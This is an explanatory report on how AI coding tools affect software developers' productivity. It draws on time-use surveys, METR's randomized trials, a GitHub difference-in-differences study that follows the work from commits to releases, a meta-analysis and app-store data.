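# AI and the automation of skilled work: what software engineering shows about productivity and the effort of finishing

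## How software is made and what final-mile work is

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Since 2022, many software engineers have worked with generative AI, systems that learn from large collections of text and code and produce more of both on request. Few skilled occupations adopted the technology earlier, and few leave such detailed records. Programmers save their changes with dates and descriptions, argue about them in writing and publish the results under version numbers, so a researcher can follow a piece of work from a single line of code to a product that people download. That makes programming a good place to study what happens to an occupation when a machine can quickly do a large part of the work but not all of it.

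### One feature, from request to maintenance

Suppose a company sells an appointment program to dental practices, and a receptionist writes in to ask whether it could text patients the day before a visit. Someone in customer support enters the request in an issue tracker, a shared list of things to fix or build. This entry, called an "issue", is the first record of the feature. A product manager and one or two developers then work out the requirements, usually in comments under the issue. They settle details the request left open, such as what time the message goes out, whether a patient can refuse it, and what to do about Monday appointments when the office is closed on Sunday. Once they agree, one developer takes the issue on.

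She writes the code on a branch, a separate line of the project where unfinished work cannot disrupt anyone else's. Periodically she saves a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description, and the team can later reverse any one commit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, calls commits the fundamental unit of this kind of record-keeping. The false starts and thinking time that precede a commit leave no trace in the project's history.

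When the code works on her own machine, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her changes to the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it collects the discussion, the commits, the results of automated tests and a view of every changed line. A colleague then reviews it. Some companies have a more formal review process than others. At Google, where review is compulsory, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analyzed the logs of about nine million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016 and found a light process, with small changes, quick rounds and a single reviewer. The employee who had introduced the practice told Sadowski that its main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. This aim, which is distinct from catching errors, matters for AI-written code because such code may run well even when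 nobody on the team can explain it.

After the reviewer approves and the tests pass, the author or a maintainer merges the branch, and GitHub logs the merge. The reminder is now in the main code, but dentists don't get it until a release, when someone on the team packages the software under a new version number with a list of what changed. Then maintenance begins. Patients reply to the texts and nobody reads the replies, and the phone company changes its service. Support staff file new issues, developers write fixes, and each fix goes through the same steps. The records from this stage are bug reports and, where the company collects it, data on how people use the program.

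Demirer and colleagues divide the middle of this process into levels: lines of code make up files, files make up commits, commits make up pull requests, pull requests make up projects, and projects lead to releases. Moving from one level to the next takes additional effort (checking, coordinating, deciding), which may come from the developer, an AI tool or both. Because each level leaves its own records, the three economists can measure output at each one separately. The levels don't include working out what the receptionist wanted or anything that happens after the release.

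### How developers spent the day before AI

Developers spent less of their time writing code than an outsider might expect. For *The Work Life of Developers* (manuscript dated January 2017), Meyer, Barton and colleagues installed monitoring software on the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies in the United States, Canada and Switzerland. It logged the active program and window every ten seconds, over 220 working days in all. Coding, which included reading and navigating code as well as writing it, took 21.0 percent of the time, or roughly an hour and a half a day. Email took 14.5 percent, work-related browsing 11.4 percent, planned and informal meetings together 9.9 percent, and reviewing other people's code 1.3 percent.

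These numbers are approximate. Another 12 percent of the time went to remote-desktop sessions that the researchers could not classify. Some of that was presumably programming, but even if all of it was, coding would still account for only a third of the time. The researchers probably undercounted meetings too, since they learned about time away from the keyboard only when a developer reported it. The sample was also small, at 20 people, and their habits varied widely. Two developers at one company spent under a minute a day on email, while the rest spent more than an hour.

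A much larger survey supports this. Meyer, Barr and colleagues gathered 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers for *Today was a Good Day* and concluded that developers spend little time on development. Thomas Zimmermann, who worked on both studies, said in a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast that about half the day went to development in a broad sense, but writing code took 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one. That is 20 and 14 percent of an eight-hour day. On these figures, a tool that eliminated the time spent writing code would have freed about a fifth of a developer's day.

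Later surveys are hard to compare with the early ones because the share of time spent coding depends heavily on what counts as coding. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024, two years after AI autocomplete came on the market, and found that they spent 11 percent of their week coding. But it divided the week into sixteen activities, counting debugging, writing tests and tidying old code separately, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security campaign at the time. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29 percent of their week writing code. Neither figure can show whether AI changed how developers spend their time.

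In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82 percent of participants said they spent less time writing code with an AI assistant than without one. Of the six activities in the questionnaire, reviewing code was the only one on which they reported spending more time. These are perceptions rather than measured hours, but they suggest that some of the time saved on writing code goes to reviewing it.

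### Three generations of tools

The first generation is autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested code as the developer typed. She could accept or ignore each suggestion, and she still put the program together herself. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers also began copying code to and from chatbots, and in September 2023 Copilot and the rival editor Cursor added a chat window to the editor. Demirer and colleagues do not count chatbots as a separate generation because people use them for so much besides programming.

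Synchronous agents appeared in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent navigates the project, edits several files, runs tests and corrects its mistakes while she watches and approves the changes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. Asynchronous agents do the job alone. GitHub introduced its own on May 19, 2025, and a developer can assign it an issue as she would assign one to a colleague. Codex and Claude Code can now run in either mode, so the two kinds differ mostly in the size of the task and how closely anyone supervises it.

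Today's agents can take a written issue, find the relevant code in a large project, change it, run the tests, fix what fails and open a pull request, all without supervision. They can add features, fix bugs and reorganize existing code this way. The developer can then merge the pull request, reject it or return it for revision.

Each result applies to the kind of AI tool in use when it was measured, not to AI in general. A measurement from 2023 concerns autocomplete or chatbots, and one from the spring of 2025 concerns the earliest agents.

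### Four things that productivity can mean

Whether AI makes developers more productive depends on which output one has in mind. The reminder feature gives at least four candidates.

One measure is time per task, or how many hours the developer needs to finish the issue. Another is the amount of code, in lines or commits, which is the easiest to count but a poor guide by itself, since a rambling solution scores higher than a neat one. People were dissatisfied with such counts long before AI. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity* (2015), a review of earlier research, considered lines of code per day and two kinds of points for estimating the size of a program, and found all of them unsatisfying.

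A third meaning is finished features, which researchers can approximate by counting merged pull requests or, more strictly, releases. The last is value to users, which here means whether the dental practices switch the reminders on and whether fewer patients miss their appointments. Demirer and colleagues approximate use with ratings and downloads from app marketplaces. That is reasonable for consumer apps, but, as they acknowledge, it leaves out software for businesses, so the dental program would not appear in their data.

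Productivity can rise on some of these four measures and not on others. A developer might write the reminder in an hour instead of a day and produce twice as many lines of code, but still wait a week for a reviewer and ship a feature that the practices turn off because it texts people who have already cancelled. She has gained a lot by the first two measures and hardly at all by the other two.

Surveys often report a different measure, which is how productive people feel. In the 2024 Microsoft survey, 83.7 percent of those who used AI tools daily called their previous week productive, a higher share than among less frequent users. But daily users may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how much of their job is programming. To measure the effect of the tool itself, researchers need a comparison that accounts for such differences. Two study designs have supplied most of the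 evidence.

### Two ways to measure a gain

A randomized trial assigns a tool to people or tasks by chance. The groups with and without the tool then have roughly the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, or of easy and hard tasks, so a clear difference in results is most likely due to the tool. The research organization METR ran such a trial with experienced developers and the AI tools of early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers worked on real issues in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each issue. The researchers compared how long the two sets of issues took. They also labeled what the developers were doing in screen recordings for 74 issues. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code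 and looking things up, and instead spent time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

Random assignment does not balance everything in a small trial. In METR's trial, the issues on which developers could use AI were slightly harder than the rest, judging by forecasts of how long each would take without it. The raw comparison showed a 34 percent slowdown with AI, and adjusting for difficulty reduced the estimate to 19 percent. Trials also take time to run, and AI tools change every few months, so the results may describe a product that hardly anyone still uses. Trials are better suited to measuring time per task than to studying releases, which can come months after the work on any one issue.

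Difference-in-differences uses records of what people did outside an experiment. In an invented example, developers who adopt an agent go from 10 commits a week to 16, while similar developers who don't adopt it go from 10 to 12 over the same period. The researcher subtracts the second group's gain of 2 from the adopters' gain of 6 and credits the tool with the remaining 4. This assumes that the adopters would also have gained 2 without the tool. Nobody can observe this assumption, called parallel trends, directly, but it is more believable if the two groups' commit rates had changed by similar amounts for some time beforehand.

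The GitHub study uses a version of this design. By 2025 a developer with no visible sign of AI use might well have been using it privately, which would spoil the comparison. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The two had to have similar activity over the previous twelve weeks and also on the matched date, because people tend to take up a tool on a day when they are already working. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, where a large apparent effect would have suggested a flaw in the method. These precautions are sensible but don't remove the problem completely. A developer may start using an agent because a big project is about to begin, and twelve weeks of history would not reveal that. In exchange, the design allows a large sample and covers every stage of the work up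 to the release.

### The other ninety percent

Programmers were complaining about the end of projects long before AI coding tools existed. In September 1985, Jon Bentley's column in *Communications of the ACM* printed a joke by Tom Cargill of Bell Labs: the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the time, and the remaining 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. The times add up to 180 percent because projects overrun near the end, when everyone believed they were almost done. Nobody measured those figures, but the saying has lasted because people keep recognizing their own projects in it.

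A year later, Fred Brooks's essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986) offered a way to tell which difficulties a better tool can remove. It separated accidental difficulty, which engineers create for themselves and can therefore fix, from essential difficulty, which belongs to the problem itself. Programmers once had to write in the primitive instructions of a particular machine, an accidental difficulty that modern programming languages largely removed. In the dental program, the exact format that the phone company requires for a text message is accidental, while the choice of whether to send a fourteen-year-old's reminder to the child or to a parent is essential, because someone has to make it however the code gets written. Brooks argued that the accidental part had already shrunk so far that no single invention would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a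 decade.

AI can end up doing some of the essential part as well as the accidental part, so his distinction does not neatly divide the work between machines and people. A coding agent given the reminder issue will make some choice about the fourteen-year-old, perhaps a good one, and perhaps without mentioning it. The difficulty is then for someone to notice that the agent made a choice and judge whether it was right.

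Much of that noticing and judging belongs to final-mile work, the work between a draft that mostly functions and a result that someone accepts, uses and takes responsibility for. It includes later steps in the chain, such as review and release, but also a good deal of ordinary programming, such as the code for patients who share a phone number or who cancelled an hour ago. The early conversation about what the receptionist wanted is not part of it, unless the draft reveals a misunderstanding and people have to repeat that conversation. A developer with an agent may now have a mostly functioning draft the same afternoon the request comes in. How much does the agent help with the work between that draft and a reminder that the dental practices rely on, and what limits the gain?

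## How much faster developers finish single tasks

Researchers have most carefully studied the narrowest part of that question, which is how much sooner a developer finishes a given task with AI than without it. In the randomized trials published since 2023, developers using AI took anywhere from less than half as long to about a fifth longer. The trials differ in their participants, the code they worked on and the generation of tools they used.

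### Trials of autocomplete and chat

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2023, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server, a program that answers requests from browsers, in JavaScript. Developers with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster, in less than half the time the others needed, according to *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026). All the developers could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass. METR objected, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, that little real software work looks like this and that the AI had probably met many similar servers in its training data. The experiment is good evidence that autocomplete helps with a small, familiar, self-contained job, but weak evidence about the dental reminder, which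 has to fit into years of existing code.

Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm, which *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes only as a member of the Fortune 100. Developers with access to the AI tool completed 26 percent more tasks. This figure measures output rather than time, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with the other trials. If developers work the same hours and the tasks stay the same size, each task takes 1/1.26, or 79 percent, of the time it used to, a saving of about 21 percent.

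Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, but these may not have stayed the same size, because a developer with a new tool may start dividing her work into smaller pull requests. The gains also differed by company. Li and colleagues cite another paper by Cui's group, in which access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft but only 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture.

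Google's internal trial, by Paradis and colleagues (2024), measured time directly. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that it involved 96 full-time engineers and one complex task of the kind the company's staff might face. The engineers tried three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the surrounding code, and one that turns written instructions into code. They finished about 21 percent faster. That matches the converted figure from Cui's experiments, which is some evidence that the smaller-task problem did not create the whole gain there.

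Other early trials found larger effects but used looser measures. Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) found that developers wrote 55 percent more lines of code. Weber and colleagues (2024) found that developers met the requirements of an artificial task at a 65 percent higher rate. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that all these trials tested autocomplete or chat, not agents.

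### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR designed its trial of February to June 2025 to be closer to ordinary work. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and had contributed about 1,500 commits each. The projects were about ten years old on average, with more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues that needed doing and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without.

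When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they chose, or none. Most chose the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which gave them both a chat window and an early synchronous agent. They reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested after the pull request. METR therefore measured some of the work of finishing a task as well as drafting the code. Developers in Peng's experiment only had to pass a set of tests.

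METR defined the effect as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one, so a negative result means AI saved time. The confidence interval for the 19 percent slowdown (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a 2 percent slowdown to a 39 percent slowdown.

Hardly anyone expected a slowdown. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. METR also asked 34 economics experts, who predicted a 39 percent cut, and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted 38 percent. After weeks of using AI, the developers still believed it had saved them 20 percent. For an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, later thought they had needed 80, and actually took 119.

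The developers could generally tell long issues from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected how long they took. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for those without, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Part of the explanation may be that AI made the work easier but not faster. One developer said it "felt like less effort", and another admitted not really thinking about some of the problems. But a third noticed no difference in effort, so METR left this explanation open. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they found it useful, whether or not it saved them time.

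### Why AI may have slowed them down

The developers' optimism may have contributed to the slowdown. They were free to ignore the tools, so anyone who noticed a loss could have stopped using them, and the average effect should have been no worse than zero. But developers who believed that AI was saving them a fifth of their time had no reason to stop.

METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this optimism. Three of the others were the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and the unreliability of the AI's output. The developers knew the code extremely well, so AI had less to contribute. Some participants said the AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of these large projects, which they then had to find and remove. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and 56 percent said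 they often had to make major changes to clean up what they accepted. Three quarters read every line of the AI's output. In the recordings, reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9 percent of the time when AI was allowed.

The last cause is unwritten knowledge. One developer described a line of code that the project had to keep because of a strange case involving older versions. He found this sort of knowledge very hard to convey to the model in an instruction. The dental program must have many such lines. A draft that deletes one may pass every test and still fail in the one practice that depends on it.

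These explanations are plausible but tentative. METR compared small groups of issues and warned readers not to rely on any single comparison.

### How far to trust the result

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the interval nearly reaches zero. The interval also covers only chance variation within this group, not how the effect might differ for other people and other code. METR said its participants did not represent most software developers, and its results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

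A lack of basic skill with the tools is unlikely to have caused the slowdown. Almost all the developers had used something like ChatGPT, but only 44 percent had used Cursor, and METR found a similar slowdown among those who had. The result changed little when METR left out each developer's first eight issues with AI, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. A few hundred hours of practice might still make a difference.

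There is only weak evidence that the developers got more done in the extra time. They wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast work with AI, but that difference could easily be chance. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks also showed a smaller slowdown than the rest. If extra work explained the slowdown, theirs should have been larger.

Some weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The developers knew when they were using AI, and several said that being in an experiment made them overuse it. They also chose the order of their issues after the coin flip, so they might have saved the ones with AI for when they were tired. The issues were also fairly small. METR got similar results with other ways of measuring time and other statistical models, but it could not rule out every effect of the experiment itself.

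These caveats give little reason to think that AI was saving these 16 developers time in the spring of 2025, but they are good reason not to apply the 19 percent slowdown to other developers, and especially not to later tools. The gap between how fast the developers felt they worked and their measured speed may be the more lasting finding, because it affects how to read every survey in which developers estimate their own gains.

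### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers described each task in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it.

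The ten returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a gain. But the change since the first trial suggests improvement, at least among the returning developers.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would forbid AI on half their tasks, and they were probably those who expected the most from it. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

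If developers leave out the tasks where AI would help most, a trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 10 percent of the time on five of them and 70 percent on the other five, for an average of 40 percent. She doesn't want to do the second kind by hand, so she keeps three of them out of the trial. The average saving on the remaining seven is about 27 percent. Even though a fair coin decides which tasks she does with AI and she reports her time honestly, the trial misses about a third of the gain. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

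METR probably made this worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50, which meant developers gave up less money by refusing an unpleasant task. Some also left tasks unfinished when they didn't get the random assignment they wanted, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Agents created a different problem by making it hard to tell how long a task took. A developer might start an agent on the reminder feature and fix an unrelated bug while it ran. Counting the whole hour would overstate the time the reminder took, but to count only the minutes she spent on it, she would have to reconstruct them from memory. People who run several agents at once have this problem all day. A few participants also said that the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI, so equal times with and without AI would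 not mean they had done the same work.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, given which people and tasks were missing from the sample, but the data can't show how much more. If a minority of tasks were missing, as METR believes, the average gain might be only moderately higher than estimated, though the most enthusiastic users could be gaining far more than anyone in the sample.

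### What METR has measured since

Working without AI had become so unpopular that METR looked for methods that did not require it. In one analysis, METR (2026) used 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026, all by seven of its own technical staff. Another AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, which it estimated from when they typed messages. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

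METR calls these ratios a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several reasons. The model tended to estimate longer times than people did. Staff used Claude Code where they expected it to help, so the sessions leave out the rest of their day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding at four times her old speed and another four in meetings, which go no faster. Those eight hours of work would once have taken 20, so her overall gain is 2.5 times, not 4. Some of the work would also never have happened without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, such work made up about 47 percent of the estimated time.

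The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents, averaging more than two at once, while the others mostly ran one. Running several agents at once may be a real source of speed that a trial of one task at a time would not measure. People with spare agents may also give them less important tasks.

In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguished three kinds of gain that can differ after such changes: the time saved on tasks a person would have done anyway, the time saved on the tasks they do now that they have AI, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose the dental company's developer uses an agent to build a chart of reminders sent per week. It takes her 20 minutes instead of two days. The time saving is large, but nobody had wanted the chart enough to spend two days on it, so the gain in value is small.

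METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, about this distinction between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Even these value estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group.

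Developers in the early 2025 trial overestimated their speedup by about 40 percentage points, but that figure may not apply to such answers. The trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both beliefs and measured times from the same people, and it involved 16 developers using much weaker tools. Nobody knows whether people using current agents overestimate by more, by less or at all.

METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), again used random assignment, but no one had to give up AI. This November 2026 pilot randomly assigned participants to either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script that trains an AI model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times over the older model.

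This design avoids the main problems of the previous trial because all participants use AI and none of them choose the tasks, so they can't refuse to work without AI or withhold tasks. However, it can measure only the gain from a better model, not the total gain from AI. Success is also unusually easy to measure in this task, since participants could run the script and see at once whether it had become faster, while the dental company may need months to find out whether its reminders work.

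According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This estimate measures research progress across a whole company, so it doesn't show how long a single task takes.

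### How widely the results vary

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025, ten of which were randomized. Some studies measured time and others counted commits or lines of code, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which divides the difference between the groups with and without AI by the variation within the groups.

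The pooled g was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If productivity follows a bell curve, this moderate gain puts the average developer with AI ahead of about 63 percent of those without it.

The effects varied widely around the average, however, and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Maier and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.22, a standard deviation of about 0.47, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower productivity in roughly one in four comparable settings.

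The study setting accounted for about a third of this variation. The effect size (g) was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not clearly different from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and well defined, and they rarely involve old code or other people. Studies with a lower risk of bias also had smaller effects (0.08, compared with 0.50 for studies with a higher risk), although that difference might be due to chance.

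Maier and colleagues added the studies one by one in order of publication and found that the pooled effect stayed about the same. They took this as a sign that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The inference is weak because each new study is averaged with all the earlier ones, so the pooled effect changes slowly. Six of the 14 studies tested GitHub Copilot, and an improvement that came with the agents of late 2025 or 2026 would barely show in this data.

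Results also vary because researchers mean different things by productivity. In their November 2026 review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach counted 187 different measures in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. They concluded that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not allow a simple answer that holds across contexts.

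### Novices, experts and the age of the code

The evidence is mixed for the common view that AI helps novices more than experts. In Cui's experiments, developers who had joined their company recently gained more than the others. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports that senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing measurable. In the meta-analysis, the participants' level did not explain a statistically significant part of the variation in results, but with so few studies, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

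Familiarity with the particular task may matter more than years of experience, since a programmer can be an expert in one part of a program and close to a novice in another. Everyone in METR's early-2025 trial was an expert by any usual standard, but AI slowed them down more on issues where they said they had a lot of previous exposure, and on those they could do without looking anything up. One developer who had never used Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought that AI had saved him three hours. Another, who maintained a very specialized part of a project, saw no way for an agent to do better than he could.

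The effect of the code's age is just as hard to isolate. Gains were largest on small new programs and smallest on mature projects, but the developers on mature projects also knew their code best, and their pull requests had to satisfy a demanding reviewer. METR's late-2025 trial found the opposite pattern: the new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects, had a smaller measured gain than the returning developers. That difference may not be real, because many tasks were missing from the trial and the confidence intervals were wide.

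Separating these influences would require a trial that gave the same developers both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, in both old and new code, and randomly assigned which tasks they could use an agent for. None of these trials did that, and researchers trying it now would have to find developers willing to do half the work without an agent.

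## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Developers who finish single tasks sooner do not necessarily ship more software. The trials could not show whether they do, because they ended when the code worked or a reviewer accepted it. Two large studies from 2026 go further, one tracking individual developers on GitHub up to the release and the other tracking companies up to the finished work item. In both, coding agents increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software.

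### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used Copilot and when. They identified autocomplete users as people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when autocomplete was its only AI feature. They identified Claude Code users by a file called CLAUDE.md, which the tool reads at the start of a conversation, and users of asynchronous agents by the pull requests those agents opened. They followed each developer for 30 weeks after the first sign of use and relied mainly on weeks 21 to 30, because people often use a new tool intensively at first before their usage settles.

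In those later weeks, autocomplete users made 36 percent more commits than expected from their matched controls. Synchronous agents raised commits by 109 percent, and asynchronous agents wrote further commits equal to 34 percent of the developer's earlier total. Adding these effects and rounding gives the cumulative gains that Demirer and colleagues report: 40 percent for autocomplete, 140 percent with a synchronous agent added, and 180 percent with both kinds of agent.

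The gains are much smaller near the end of the process. These are the increases at each stage in weeks 21 to 30:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

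The gains from the three generations add up to about 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases. Asynchronous agents have no release estimate because they cannot publish a release themselves. The synchronous column pools users of both kinds of agent, so it should already count releases that asynchronous agents contributed to. Asynchronous agents also break the pattern by having a larger effect on pull requests than on commits, presumably because they open pull requests without waiting for anyone.

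An increase of 741 percent means more than eight times as much code, and some of that is padding, since agents tend to write at length. Padding can't explain the whole decline, because it doesn't affect the number of pull requests or releases, and the decline also appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. There is little sign that AI led developers to split the same work into smaller commits and pull requests, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall. Such splitting would inflate the later counts, so the true decline would be even steeper than the measured one.

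The 20 percent increase in releases also averages products with very different results. Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases. The estimated increase was 1 percent for users of GitHub's synchronous agent and close to zero for Codex users, even though Codex users made 94 percent more commits. Claude Code may be the better tool, or its users may be more skilled, since people mostly run it by typing commands in a terminal. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

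### Checks on the GitHub estimates

Developers may adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would inflate its measured effect. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues studied two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on different computers. Adopters of each tool made many more commits at first, but the increase soon shrank to 23 percent for Docker and to no clear lasting effect for GitHub Pro. Docker may make developers more productive, so 23 percent is a cautious upper limit for the bias. Subtracting all of it would still leave synchronous agents with an 86 percent gain in commits. The estimated gain in releases is only 20 percent, which leaves much less margin for bias, although the two non-AI tools had far smaller effects than the AI tools at every stage.

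The GitHub estimates by Demirer and colleagues and the field experiments by Cui's group both show that autocomplete helped, but they do not agree closely on how much. Demirer and colleagues describe their autocomplete estimate of 36 percent as consistent with the experiments, in which developers completed 26 percent more tasks. But the experiments counted pull requests, and the GitHub estimate for pull requests is 11 percent.

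All the GitHub figures are averages of individual percentage changes, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined commits rise by only 11 percent. The averages overstate the growth in total commits because the least active developers gained most. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent in the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 commits a week. Weighting each group by its earlier commits gives an increase in total commits of roughly 70 percent, rather than 109 percent.

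The release figure covers only the minority of agent users who had published something in the eleven weeks before adopting the tool. The researchers left out the rest, almost nine in ten, because a percentage change can't be calculated from a starting value of zero. The figure therefore excludes anyone who published a first program only because an agent made it possible.

Totals for the whole of GitHub are also consistent with a gain that shrinks on the way to finished products. By early 2026, Claude Code had written or signed more than 5 percent of all commits in public projects. Its actual share was probably higher, since developers often commit its work under their own names. From early 2025, both merged pull requests and new projects rose above the trend of the previous six years, merged pull requests by more. These platform-wide trends can't show what caused them, however.

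### More apps, but no more use of them

App store data include the newcomers that the release estimate leaves out. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data on four marketplaces up to May 2026. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. In the Chrome Web Store, which distributes add-ons for Google's browser, the monthly number rose from around 5,000 in 2023 to 13,000, though it had begun to climb in 2024, before agents were available. On Google Play, the number had been falling for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

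The researchers then measured how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They counted ratings for Apple and installations for the two Google stores, and had no comparable figures for SourceForge. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled. The total for each month's batch stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google Play and continued to fall for Chrome. It would have grown along with the number of apps if the additional apps had found additional users.

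A larger share of new apps also failed to attract even a small audience. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. The share of Chrome add-ons with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent, and Google Play had a smaller increase.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The additional apps may be worse. AI makes it easy to produce an app that a store will accept, but developers still have to test, polish and revise it until people want it, and that ease may also attract weaker ideas. Alternatively, the apps may be as good as before, but people's attention is limited. A store's search results and recommendations do not expand when the number of apps doubles, so each new app gets a smaller share. Better tools for testing and revision would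 help if the first explanation is right, but under the second, even excellent apps would mostly take users from one another.

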